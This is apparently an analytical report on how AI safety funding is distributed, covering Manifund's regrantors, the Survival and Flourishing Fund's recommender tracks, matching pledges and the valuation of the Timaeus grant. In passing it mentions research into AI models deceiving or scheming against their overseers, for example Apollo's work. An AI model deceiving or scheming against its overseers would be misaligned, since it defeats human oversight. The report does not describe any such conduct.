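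ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year when Becker found it. Manifund was its first outside funder. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided China partly because they knew too little about it and partly for political reasons. The newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 by spring 2025, and Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, later began supporting it too.

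Neuronpedia, originally a game, also got its first funding from its $2,500 grant. It later received money from several other funders, including SFF and AISTOF. Bloom had already worked independently for six months, and his grant paid for another six. Dylan Mavrides, an individual donor, matched Abramovitch's $25,000 grant to Bloom. Manifund's retrospective doesn't mention Mavrides, though he gave half of Bloom's money on the site. The grants to Long, ChinaTalk, Neuronpedia and Bloom totaled $72,700, about 2% of what regrantors gave before the 2025 program.

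The larger successes are weaker evidence. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Manifund calls that grant less exciting for this reason. The WMDP benchmark is a set of about 3,600 questions on hazardous topics such as biological weapons and hacking, which researchers use to test "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. A doctoral student and an undergraduate used the $190,000 to pay consultants to help write the questions. The benchmark succeeded, but Hendrycks was funding his own organization's project, and for that reason he compared the grant to one that Manifund had criticized.

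### The grants Manifund regretted a little

Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, described three regrants, totaling $550,000, that he thought were a poor fit for the program. He had just joined Manifund's staff and said he had low confidence in his views. Chen added that the three grantees did good work and that the question was whether regranting had achieved anything ordinary donations would not have.

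Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to try out a new benchmark whose details were confidential. Richardson disliked the secrecy because other funders could not learn anything from the proposal. Open Philanthropy and SFF also funded Epoch, and he wondered whether they thought less of this project. He also feared that a benchmark could speed up AI development, because companies need good tests to train their models on.

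Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication that his own Center for AI Safety was starting and that he later edited. Richardson argued that a donor who values Hendrycks's organization can give to it directly, and that regranting is for donors who want to use his judgment of other people's work. Hendrycks objected to the use of this grant as an example because AI Frontiers was only weeks old. The grant still shows the limits of Manifund's review, because the staff approved it and later cited it as a poor use of the program.

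Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave replied that it was one of very few policy groups to gain any traction in the European Union, and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. SaferAI is therefore a much better fit for reducing dependence on the dominant funder than Richardson's review suggests. Other grantmakers are useful for supporting groups that cannot take that funder's money, even if those groups already have some other donors.

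Chen noticed that such grants were usually above $100,000, came from one very active regrantor, and went to organizations that already had funding. He did not want to ban them, since a good organization can sometimes use another dollar better than a new organization can. But in 2025 Manifund chose more regrantors and gave each a smaller budget.

### Did the Timaeus stake grow 53-fold?

Manifund's most ambitious claim concerns Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit, Resolution, with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. In July Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported the dominant funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

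Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times as much. Manifund's $143,200 would then have become about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that its regrantors had given in total:

$$\frac{143{,}200}{599{,}700} \times 0.20 \times \$160\text{ million} \approx \$7.6\text{ million}.$$

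Manifund's $599,700 figure counts other 2023 funders, including $455,000 that it attributes to SFF. SFF's published list splits that money into $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed. By the same formula, SFF's $426,000 is worth $22.7 million, three times the value of Manifund's stake. On this measure, SFF's panel of recommenders looks at least as good as the regrantors, because both backed the same grantee and the panel gave more.

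The formula also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, but keeps its own stake undiminished through the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the fraction is $e$, the stake should be worth

$$\$7.6\text{ million} \times (1-e)^3.$$

Unless $e$ is below about 12%, this is less than the $5.2 million that the stake supposedly repays. The result also depends on how much of Resolution's grant one counts, because only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs.

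| Assumptions | Growth | Value of Manifund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Half the credit to Timaeus instead of 20% | 133-fold | $19.1M |
| Only the certain $108M | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| Timaeus sells 20% of itself each year | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| Certain $108M and 20% sold each year | 18-fold | $2.6M |

Timaeus's share of the credit is a matter of judgment. Four of the seven founders Resolution names are from Timaeus, and three of those four were on the team that applied to Manifund in 2023, which supports a share of about half. However, Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute. If Irving was the main reason for the grant, 20% may be too high.

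Much of the growth also has little to do with Timaeus. The dominant funder's AI safety budget grew about 22-fold between 2023 and 2026, based on McAleese's count for 2023 and Manifund's forecast for 2026, which differ in what they include. Even a project that only kept its share of that budget would have looked like a very successful investment.

The deeper problem is that the $160 million mostly reflects how much Resolution plans to spend. It is a grant from one funder to pay for salaries and computing, whereas a startup's valuation comes from investors who compete to buy a share of its future profits. An equally valuable research group that needed only pens and paper would score far lower by this measure.

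Scoring regrantors by that decision also makes the dominant funder the judge of whether they did well. A regrantor gets no credit for backing good work that Coefficient Giving will never support, but scores highly for predicting what it will fund later. The FTX Future Fund's pay for regrantors had a milder version of this problem. The Timaeus grant is fairly good evidence of early judgment, since four regrantors backed people who later impressed a much larger funder, but it is almost no evidence that regranting reduced dependence on that funder.

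Dependence on one funder increased in this case. In 2023 Timaeus had money from Manifund's regrantors, SFF and Lightspeed. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, though Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. Coefficient Giving's grant includes a small budget for Resolution to regrant to other alignment researchers, so Resolution will make some funding decisions, but with Coefficient Giving's money.

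### The case for being early

Manifund's argument for speed does not depend on the 53-fold figure. It contrasts venture capitalists, who compete to back a promising company first, with charitable funders, who more often wait for one another to give, the "donor chicken" that Habryka had complained of. Manifund also thinks AI may advance so quickly that starting a safety project three months earlier could matter a great deal. It argues that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because nobody's network is wide enough to cover every opportunity.

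Timaeus's proposal to Manifund disclosed that it had already sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF. The regrants came in August 2023, and SFF's grant followed in the fall. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the other money anyway. If so, the regrants probably let Timaeus start a few months earlier and gave it some security, which is worth much less than a 24% stake in everything it later did.

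Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, told Manifund that the money let the team start months earlier. He was also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' published reasons for funding it had helped significantly in winning later money from SFF and others. Hoogland has reason to be grateful to Manifund, but he was in a good position to know. Hubinger, the main regrantor, had mentored him and knew things about the team that the proposal could not have shown a stranger. If SFF's recommenders relied on Hubinger's published opinion, Timaeus got its money faster, but SFF's decision was less independent than it appears.

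Manifund has overstated Open Philanthropy's share of one smaller grant. In 2024 two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Kidd, gave $9,000 to Gavin Leech for an annual overview of AI safety research. According to Richardson, an Open Philanthropy employee heard about it through Manifund's forum post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says the dominant funder paid for "the rest". Publicity did bring in more money, but Open Philanthropy supplied only about a fifth of the total. Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been especially good.

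Regranting did not stop funders from waiting for one another, either. Chen remembered "a bit of 'regrantor game of chicken'" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought both were obviously good but it was unclear whose budget should pay. SFF's recommenders had faced the same incentive to wait in 2021, and Manifund's regrantors had no cost-sharing rule like Lightspeed's to weaken it.

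## Separate tracks at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025–2026

Manifund gave each regrantor a budget and mostly let them choose grants alone. SFF kept one donor, one pool of applicants and one calculation, but divided its recommenders into panels with different concerns. SFF first did this in 2024. In 2025, one of the new panels directed almost as much money as the main panel.

### Three panels and an average

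The Main Track has six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track focuses on preventing concentrations of authority and using AI to protect liberties such as free speech, privacy and the self-government of separate territories. The Fairness Track focuses on using AI to help people with little power and on resisting monopolies in AI development. Applicants can flag an application for either track, but the flag only draws attention to the application. Recommenders on every track may fund any eligible applicant.

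The program also simulates a thirteenth recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which spends its own budget using the average of the twelve human recommenders' marginal utility functions. This partly restores the committee-style decision-making that the S-process was designed to avoid, since an average favors applicants whom many people like moderately. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund described a plain average, which gives more influence to recommenders who assign high values to every applicant. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) adds a weighting that gives each person equal influence, which would fix this.

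The table compares the two years. The last column divides each track's 2025 total by its number of recommenders.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 | 2025 estimate | Per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78M | $14.97M | 44% | $6–12M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | $3.29M | $13.99M | 41% | $2–4M | $4.7M |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69M | $3.58M | 10% | none | – |
| Fairness Track | $2.26M | $1.80M | 5% | $2–4M | $0.6M |
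| Total | $19.01M | $34.33M | 100% | $10–20M | |

The Freedom Track accounts for 70% of the growth between the two years. On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender, whereas in Mowshowitz's 2021 round the most influential person had two or three times as much as the least influential. Even if the recommenders within each track had equal budgets, the round had only about 10 effective deciders, counting the synthetic mean as one.

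### Who the recommenders were

Nine of the twelve people in the 2025 round let SFF publish their names. The Main Track included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge. The Freedom Track included Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics and standards. The Fairness Track included Irene Solaiman, who led policy work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models; the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh; and the researcher Bálint Gyevnár.

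The Main Track's named members were therefore mostly people already well known in AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh's program at Cambridge had received $280,000 from SFF the year before. The clearest outsiders were the three Fairness recommenders, who come from research on AI's present effects on society and controlled 5% of the money. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár have written together, so their judgments may be less independent than their two budgets suggest. Watson is also an outsider by background, but SFF publishes totals only for whole tracks, so the amount she directed is unknown.

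Some of the variety also dated from 2024, when Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman served on the same tracks. The named Main Track members that year were the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus received $750,000 in 2025, when Turan was no longer a named recommender. As in SFF's early rounds, people in this field are often recommenders one year and grantees another.

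### How the Freedom Track came to direct $14 million

The tracks' budgets follow from Tallinn's deference settings for each recommender. The program gives each next dollar of his money to whichever recommender he values most at that point. If the functions he enters are straight lines, recommender $i$ ends with a budget of

$$b_i = m_i\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{v_i}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the value he puts on the first dollar, $m_i$ is the sum beyond which he would want that person to direct nothing more, and $\lambda$ is the value of the last dollar he spends anywhere.

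The panels' shares can change a lot with the size of a round, as an invented example shows. Suppose Tallinn values the first dollar through panel A at 10 and through panel B at 6, but would stop deferring to A at $15 million and to B only at $30 million. In a $10 million round, A gets $6.9 million and B gets $3.1 million. In a $30 million round, A gets $11.5 million and B gets $18.5 million. B's share doubles from 31% to 62% although Tallinn's opinion of the two panels has not changed.

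The Freedom Track may have received 41% because Tallinn came to trust its recommenders more as the round went on, or because he was always willing to let them direct large sums and spent more than SFF had forecast. He can also make final adjustments to the grants, which could have affected the share. The published totals are consistent with all three explanations. In each case, the share reflects one donor's confidence in three people and is weak evidence of how many good applications concerned freedom.

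The program lets the donor simulate many ways of dividing his money and see which organizations each division would fund, so setting a recommender's budget is partly a choice between lists of grants. He can also decide the size of the round late. Every SFF round since the start of 2023 has exceeded the top of its published estimate, including a $4.1 million round in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant controls in AI hardware, which SFF had expected to total $1–4 million.

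The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) indicates how far Tallinn's settings extended. To show other donors what more money could do, SFF simulated a round with $5 million more and another with $15 million more. Tallinn's functions covered the first $5 million. He had not said whom he would trust with money beyond that, so SFF divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to his existing settings.

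If the same recommenders had been given another $5 million, about 80% of it would have gone to charities the round had already funded. The largest grants to other charities would have been $580,000 to Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund, and $360,000 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### Where the panels differed

SFF published the amount each track recommended for each of 88 grants. The table below shows some of the largest gaps between tracks, in thousands of dollars. The 2024 column gives each grantee's total in the previous round.

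| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean | Total | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 | 54 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 | none |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 128 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 1,311 | 514 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 | 383 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 | none |

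The Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's recommendation and 99% of the one for PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), which brings researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. The Main Track supplied 95% of the recommendations for both Lightcone and SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement among recommenders, because once the most enthusiastic one has funded a grantee, the others stop giving. Suppose a Main Track recommender valued MIRI's first dollar at 6, thought it could use $2 million, and could get a value of 3 from their last dollar elsewhere. Alone, they would have given MIRI $1 million. Once the Freedom Track had brought MIRI's funding past that point, they would give nothing. A zero in the table can therefore mean either that a recommender saw no value in the grantee or that they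 thought others had already given it enough.

The Main Track gave GovAI nothing, yet GovAI's synthetic mean, half of which comes from Main Track opinions, was $431,000. Either the Fairness recommenders valued GovAI so highly that they raised the average by themselves, or some Main Track members also liked it but preferred to spend their own budgets elsewhere.

By the same reasoning, at most 33 of the 88 grantees owed their money to a single track, because only 33 had just one track behind them. Of these, 19 had only the Freedom Track, 11 only the Main Track and three only the Fairness Track, although the mean added something in three of the 33 cases. Together they received $5.5 million, or 16% of the round. The Freedom Track's 19 include the European policy group The Future Society ($336,000) and the training program AI Safety Camp ($200,000). The Main Track's 11 include SecureBio ($754,000),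 which works on pandemic prevention, and the Simon Institute ($400,000), which works on international governance. Another 46 grantees, more than half of the list, received money from both the Main and the Freedom Track.

The track labels predicted the grants poorly. Applicants who had flagged their applications for freedom received $11.82 million, but the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of its money went to applicants who had not. Ten grantees received half of the track's money, led by MIRI, PIBBSS, the RAND Corporation's technology policy center and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. These are names one would expect from the Main Track. SFF noted that recommenders had crossed the boundaries so often that the division by track meant less than before.

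AI received most of the round's money whichever panel chose the grantees. A count that assigns each grantee to one or two causes puts AI at about $29.4 million, or 86%, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million depending on how one classifies organizations that do several things. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, mostly for SecureBio and SecureDNA, and the Main Track directed nearly all of the money for those two. Forecasting, longevity, fertility, mathematics and other work shared the rest.

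Two grants, $30,000 to Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, carried asterisks, which mark that a recommender publicly disowned the grant. At least two recommenders disowned the one to Ovelle Bio, a fertility company. Of that grant, $559,000 came from the Main Track and $108,000 from the synthetic mean. As in 2021, the program has no published way for an objection to count against a grant, so an average can fund a grant that two of its twelve contributors disowned.

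### MIRI on both sides of the table

Bourgon and Soares advised Tallinn in a round that recommended $1.6 million for their own organization, 30 times what it had received the year before. The 2025 announcement includes no rule on conflicts of interest. The fullest description is still Mowshowitz's account of 2021, when recommenders could not fund an applicant with whom they had a conflict. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process had stayed the same apart from a new preliminary evaluation stage, so the rule probably still applied.

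The award amounts fit that reading. If Bourgon and Soares had to recuse themselves, the two Main Track members likeliest to favor MIRI could not fund it, and the other four gave it $46,000. Recusal would explain part of the Main Track's apparent lack of enthusiasm for MIRI, but not the $1.56 million from the Freedom Track, since neither of them sat on that panel. The Freedom Track panel's budget had more than quadrupled, and MIRI had agreed to take most of its award in a form that raised its score.

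Such a rule stops people from paying themselves, but the colleagues who judge a recommender's organization may still have worked alongside that recommender for years. The rule also doesn't specify how the synthetic mean treats a conflicted person's missing opinion. Counting it as zero, rather than leaving it out, would lower the average. MIRI received nothing from the mean either way.

In a smaller example from 2024, the Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute while its founder, Mowshowitz, was on the panel. Under the 2021 rule, at least one of the other two members must have supported the grant. A recusal on a three-person track leaves two members, so an applicant with a friend on the panel needs support from only one of the others. Outsiders have no record of who recused themselves from which grant, though SFF could publish one without revealing anyone's scores.

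### Matching Pledges

The tracks changed who directed Tallinn's money, but he still supplied it. SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025 partly to bring in other donors. Tallinn pledges to match outside donations to a grantee up to a limit, and the grantee chooses a deadline and a matching rate from $0.25 to $4 per outside dollar. At a rate of $2, a grantee must raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect a full $100,000 pledge.

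Applicants also improved their standing by accepting a pledge instead of an ordinary grant, because the program counted the good that the required outside money would do. SFF awarded $8.83 million in pledges to 29 organizations, plus $0.88 million that it had already promised as Speculation Grants. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how much outside money the 29 would need to claim their pledges in full.

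| Matching rate | Organizations | Pledged | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2,273 | 9,092 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 206 | 275 |
| 1 | 22 | 5,775 | 5,775 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 306 | 204 |
| 3 | 1 | 270 | 90 |
| Total | 29 | 8,830 | 15,436 |

If all 29 succeeded, Tallinn would supply 36% of this combined $24.3 million. This would reduce dependence on him only if the outside donors would not have given anyway. FAR AI, GovAI, Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project account for 59% of the outside money. Each chose the lowest rate, which requires the most from other donors and presumably earned the largest boost. An organization that already expects several million dollars from elsewhere gives up almost nothing by promising to raise it.

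This creates a problem for the program's aim, because a new group with no other donor takes a real risk if it accepts a pledge, while an established group gets a better score for money it was going to raise anyway. The announcement doesn't require the outside money to come from a new donor, so a grant from Coefficient Giving could presumably release Tallinn's match. Coefficient Giving has said that many of its grantees want most of their money from other funders. These two large funders could then release each other's grants without a third donor.

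Everything SFF awarded MIRI, PIBBSS, FAR AI and GovAI beyond their Speculation Grants was a matching pledge. The first matching deadlines fell at the end of 2025 and the last on September 30, 2026. SFF published the awards before any of these deadlines, so the listed amounts are what the organizations could claim, which may be more than they collected.

### The gate before the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, with $14–28 million going through the three tracks and $2–4 million through each of three new "theme rounds" on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Only applicants with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed consideration. The application form requests one automatically, and speculators, the trusted individuals who make these grants, have until two weeks after the deadline to approve it. Recommenders can add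 applicants who were passed over ("whitelisting"), but this is rare. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had a Speculation Grant.

Speculation Grants began as funding for people who could not wait. They now also determine which applicants SFF considers, and Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators. The effect is clearest on the Fairness Track. In 2024, eight of its grantees without a Speculation Grant received $1.87 million, or 83% of the track's money. They included research groups at Brown, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and the University of Rhode Island, and the legal organizations JUSTICE and Foxglove. The Fairness recommenders had probably sought out several of them, much as Mowshowitz had brought in Emergent Ventures India in 2021.

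In 2025 all but $5,000 of the Fairness Track's money went to applicants who had a Speculation Grant. None of the previous year's eight recipients received anything. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, which SFF had funded as early as 2021. The next largest were $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 each for FAR AI and a responsible AI lab at Cornell.

Screening by the speculators may not be the only cause. Two of the three named Fairness recommenders were new, the track had less money, and the eight may not have applied again. Still, a panel meant to bring in unfamiliar groups moved toward familiar ones in the same year that nearly all its grantees had first passed the general speculators. Across the whole 2025 round, applications without a Speculation Grant received six of the 88 grants, for $1.4 million in total, so a Speculation Grant was not strictly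 required.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

SFF said the theme rounds were meant to diversify the kinds of organizations it supports and to reach work that earlier rounds had probably not funded. Each theme has its own recommenders, whom SFF selects for expertise in the subject and who see only applications for their theme. SFF connected each theme to AI. It argued that AI could speed up clean energy or raise demand for power, that people's treatment of animals could influence the values developers build into AI systems, and that enhanced human intelligence could help people keep pace with machines. But applicants did not need to work on AI.

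Expert recommenders do more to counter shared assumptions than a change of track name does, because a climate specialist brings knowledge that the Main Track lacks. But the same speculators serve every round. SFF told them that they didn't need to change their approach drastically, but reminded them that proposals with little chance in the past might now be eligible. They could also move an application into a theme round if they thought it had a better chance there. A carbon capture charity therefore had to persuade a generalist whom Tallinn or his advisers trusted before any climate expert had to look at its application.

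SFF also asked readers of LessWrong to suggest recommenders who knew about brain-computer interfaces, stem cells, antitrust law, free speech and other subjects. Those readers may know such people, but they are also the circle SFF was trying to reach beyond.

Companies could apply, and several had already received money in 2025, whereas SFF's first rounds funded only charities. Individuals still needed a charity to host them. By default, grantees must release their work openly, which suits a research lab better than a company with a product.

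The theme rounds can do little to reduce the concentration of AI safety funding, whatever they fund. They would distribute at most $12 million, all of it from Tallinn, to causes where AI safety's main donors provide only a small share of the money. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026 and had apparently not done so by early November.

### A main round under strain

The 2026 Main Track included Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about the danger that AI will kill everyone. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), he wrote that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities", with the risk of human extinction from AI first among them. Jaan Tallinn divides work on this risk into restrictive efforts, such as licensing large data centers, limiting the speed of training and building global off switches,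 and constructive ones, such as safety guarantees that people can check and hardware that shuts itself down. Recommenders have wide discretion, but they know Tallinn's priorities before they start.

Other recommenders had served before. Alexander, who had helped evaluate the 2024 round, announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help again, and Mowshowitz served for the fourth time. In 2021 Mowshowitz had struggled to find enough applicants worth funding. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that by 2025 good applicants were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them, and that he could not seriously investigate all the promising ones even though he worked well beyond the required hours.

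In 2026 the recommenders faced more than 200 applications that had passed the first filter. SFF expects about 30 hours of work from each recommender, which averages nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many applicants, but he still wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down". Better software and AI tools had helped, but not enough, and the rules required him to look at every application several times. He also reported that the applicants were much better than in earlier years and that he would gladly have seen far more money go to his choices.

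These conditions weaken the case that the panel makes twelve separate judgments. A recommender with nine minutes relies on reputation, friends and earlier funders' decisions, which are the same for everybody on the panel. Muehlhauser's complaint about part-time grantmakers applies more strongly here than to the six recommenders of 2021.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by another 2026 recommender, called the experience slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. It said the grants still probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Mowshowitz, apparently referring to the same post, thought its specific criticisms were valid but remained positive about SFF overall. Both writers are insiders with reasons to want the process to improve, and neither offers a way to check the estimate. Mowshowitz's preferred fix is Lightcone's new platform,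 which also uses the S-process but lets evaluators ignore subjects outside their interests.

SFF has also begun to choose some subjects in advance. In October 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #189* that SFF was offering a $5–20 million prize for helping AI companies inspect one another. At the upper end, that prize would be larger than everything SFF distributed in 2022.

According to Manifund's totals, the main round was more than twice the high end of SFF's estimate for the three tracks. The totals are not broken down by track, so it is unclear whether the Freedom Track kept its large share. Tallinn's part was almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round, so the growth came from Moskovitz's contribution.

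## Manifund and new donors from AI companies, 2025–2026

The field already relied on Moskovitz when SFF added him as a donor. Manifund has looked for donors elsewhere, at first among people with high salaries who knew little about AI safety, and since 2026 among employees of AI companies.

### The 2025 regrantors

Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced its first ten regrantors for 2025, each with at least $100,000 to grant (Manifund, 2025). They were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Joel Becker of METR (which measures what AI systems can do), Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, Lauren Mangla of Constellation, Aidan O'Gara of Longview, Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Tamay Besiroglu of the startup Mechanize, and Richard Ngo, an independent researcher. Thiergart, Besiroglu and Hobbhahn had come to Manifund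 through earlier grants to their organizations.

Manifund wanted people with good judgment, at least five free hours a month, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders covered badly. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could already get projects funded. It made an exception for O'Gara, since Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000 and he could back projects that Longview would not want to endorse publicly.

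Manifund's grant index shows no grants from O'Gara, Thiergart or Besiroglu. The other seven made grants, as did Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch, Austin Chen, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Alexandra Bates. Manifund counts 13 regrantors for the cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The index has 14 names, but two gave $100 each. The table totals the other 12 people's grants from the index, which rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

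| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Most to one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | $200,000, Forethought |
| Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $150,000, Lyptus Research |
| Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | $20,000, Luthien and Inspect Evals |
| Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $97,000, a feature film |
| Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $100,000, Apart Research |
| Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $100,000, Forethought |
| Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $50,000, Lightcone |
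| Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $40,000, two projects |
| Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000, Forethought and Lightcone |
| Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $24,000, removing weapons knowledge from AI models |
| Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $10,000, three projects |
| Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $25,000, Lightcone |

The 146 grants total about $1.98 million, and the effective number of deciders is 8.2, about the same as in 2023. Manifund set more even budgets this time, but Nanda and Becker still directed 40% of the money. Nanda and Perez, the two who worked at AI companies during the cycle, directed 28%.

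The median grant was about $6,500. Manifund had advised grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and 82 of the 146 grants were at least $5,000 but under $50,000. Another 54 were smaller and paid for things like a student's trip to present a poster. They totaled $93,000, or 5% of the money. The other ten grants were $50,000 or more and made up 43% of the money.

### Shared favorites and odd projects

Twenty-five projects each had backing from at least two regrantors, and together they received 64% of the money. Forethought, which researches how to manage a transition to a world with superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five people, all in February 2026. Nanda had asked Forethought to apply and gave $200,000. Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had opened up several areas he had not considered for his own safety research. Bates gave $50,000, Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000.

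These were not five separate discoveries, because one regrantor brought in the proposal and the others could read his reasons. Manifund presents this as an advantage of the program and says that in 2023 two regrantors added money to Timaeus because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement.

Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from Mangla, Bates, Hobbhahn and Larsen. This fit poorly with Manifund's advice that grants should be "local, small & fast", which considered an organization that had raised over $1 million too large to need a regrantor. Hobbhahn had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI models scheme against their overseers. He acknowledged that Lightcone did not match that aim, but gave it about half of his remaining money. Mangla and Larsen explained that many of the usual funders would not or could not support Lightcone, and Manifund's advice made an exception for projects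 that Open Philanthropy could see but not fund.

Other regrantors backed projects that few foundations would consider. Leech gave $97,000 and Chen $3,000 to a feature film about "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose control of society as AI takes over more of its work. Leech knew the filmmakers' earlier work and could vouch for their claim that using AI made production more than ten times cheaper.

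Larsen, Mangla and Kidd gave $80,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which AI systems that have no contact adjust their behavior by reasoning about what the others would do. Larsen wrote that several people he trusted had recommended the team. Even a grant from one person can depend on several people's judgment. Becker paid the whole $150,000 that Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, raised on Manifund, and he described his opinion of its founder as very heavily influenced by colleagues.

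### The 2026 plan

Manifund set a target of $2–5 million for 2026. With $2 million, it could run much the same program again, with 10 to 15 regrantors starting at $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each, a total of $4 million. The other $1 million would presumably top up regrantors who do well. The 35 regrantors would amount to about 25 effective deciders, three times as many as in 2025, though 75% of the starting money would go to the proven group. The full $5 million would still be less than 0.3% of what AI safety's funders expected to give in 2026.

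Manifund (2026) then published a wish list of 34 people and suggested $50,000 for each if it raised $2 million. Many had agreed, but others had not yet answered. Fifteen were former regrantors and another four ran projects that Manifund had funded early, so more than half already had close ties to the program. Manifund listed only one person under the heading for people with interesting networks, and said it wanted more. The list also includes grantmakers from other funds, whom Manifund had mostly avoided the year before. Manifund argued that they come across projects too small or too strange for their employers. A grantmaker from Coefficient Giving could fund such projects with a Manifund budget, but would probably judge them much as the dominant funder does.

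Manifund's main argument is that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 of grants often does more good than a professional's last $100,000. This can be true even if every professional is better at the job. Suppose a professional's first dollar does 10 units of good and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $20 million. A professional who spends $10 million gets about 5 units per dollar from the last $100,000. A less skilled regrantor with fewer contacts might start at 6 units and reach zero at $500,000. The regrantor's first $100,000 then averages 5.4 units per dollar, slightly more than the professional's last, but the average falls to 4.8 if the regrantor spends $200,000. With these invented numbers, many small budgets make more sense than large ones, which is a reason to doubt the $200,000 budgets in the more ambitious plan.

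Manifund also argued that a foundation hiring more professionals is limited by recruitment, management and trust, whereas a regranting program can give people small budgets and increase the amounts if their grants go well. It cited Becker as someone the program had developed. He began as one of the less-known regrantors in 2023, joined METR, and was working at Anthropic by the time of the 2026 wish list.

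The best objection is Muehlhauser's about SFF, that part-timers may not know why professionals have left a project unfunded. The first $100,000 is also better only if it goes to projects the professionals missed, and some of the 2025 money went to groups they knew well. When Nanda explained a $60,000 grant for an AI blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk, he said he thought existing funders had overlooked the fellowship, not examined and rejected it. He may have been right, but most regrantors have no reliable way to check.

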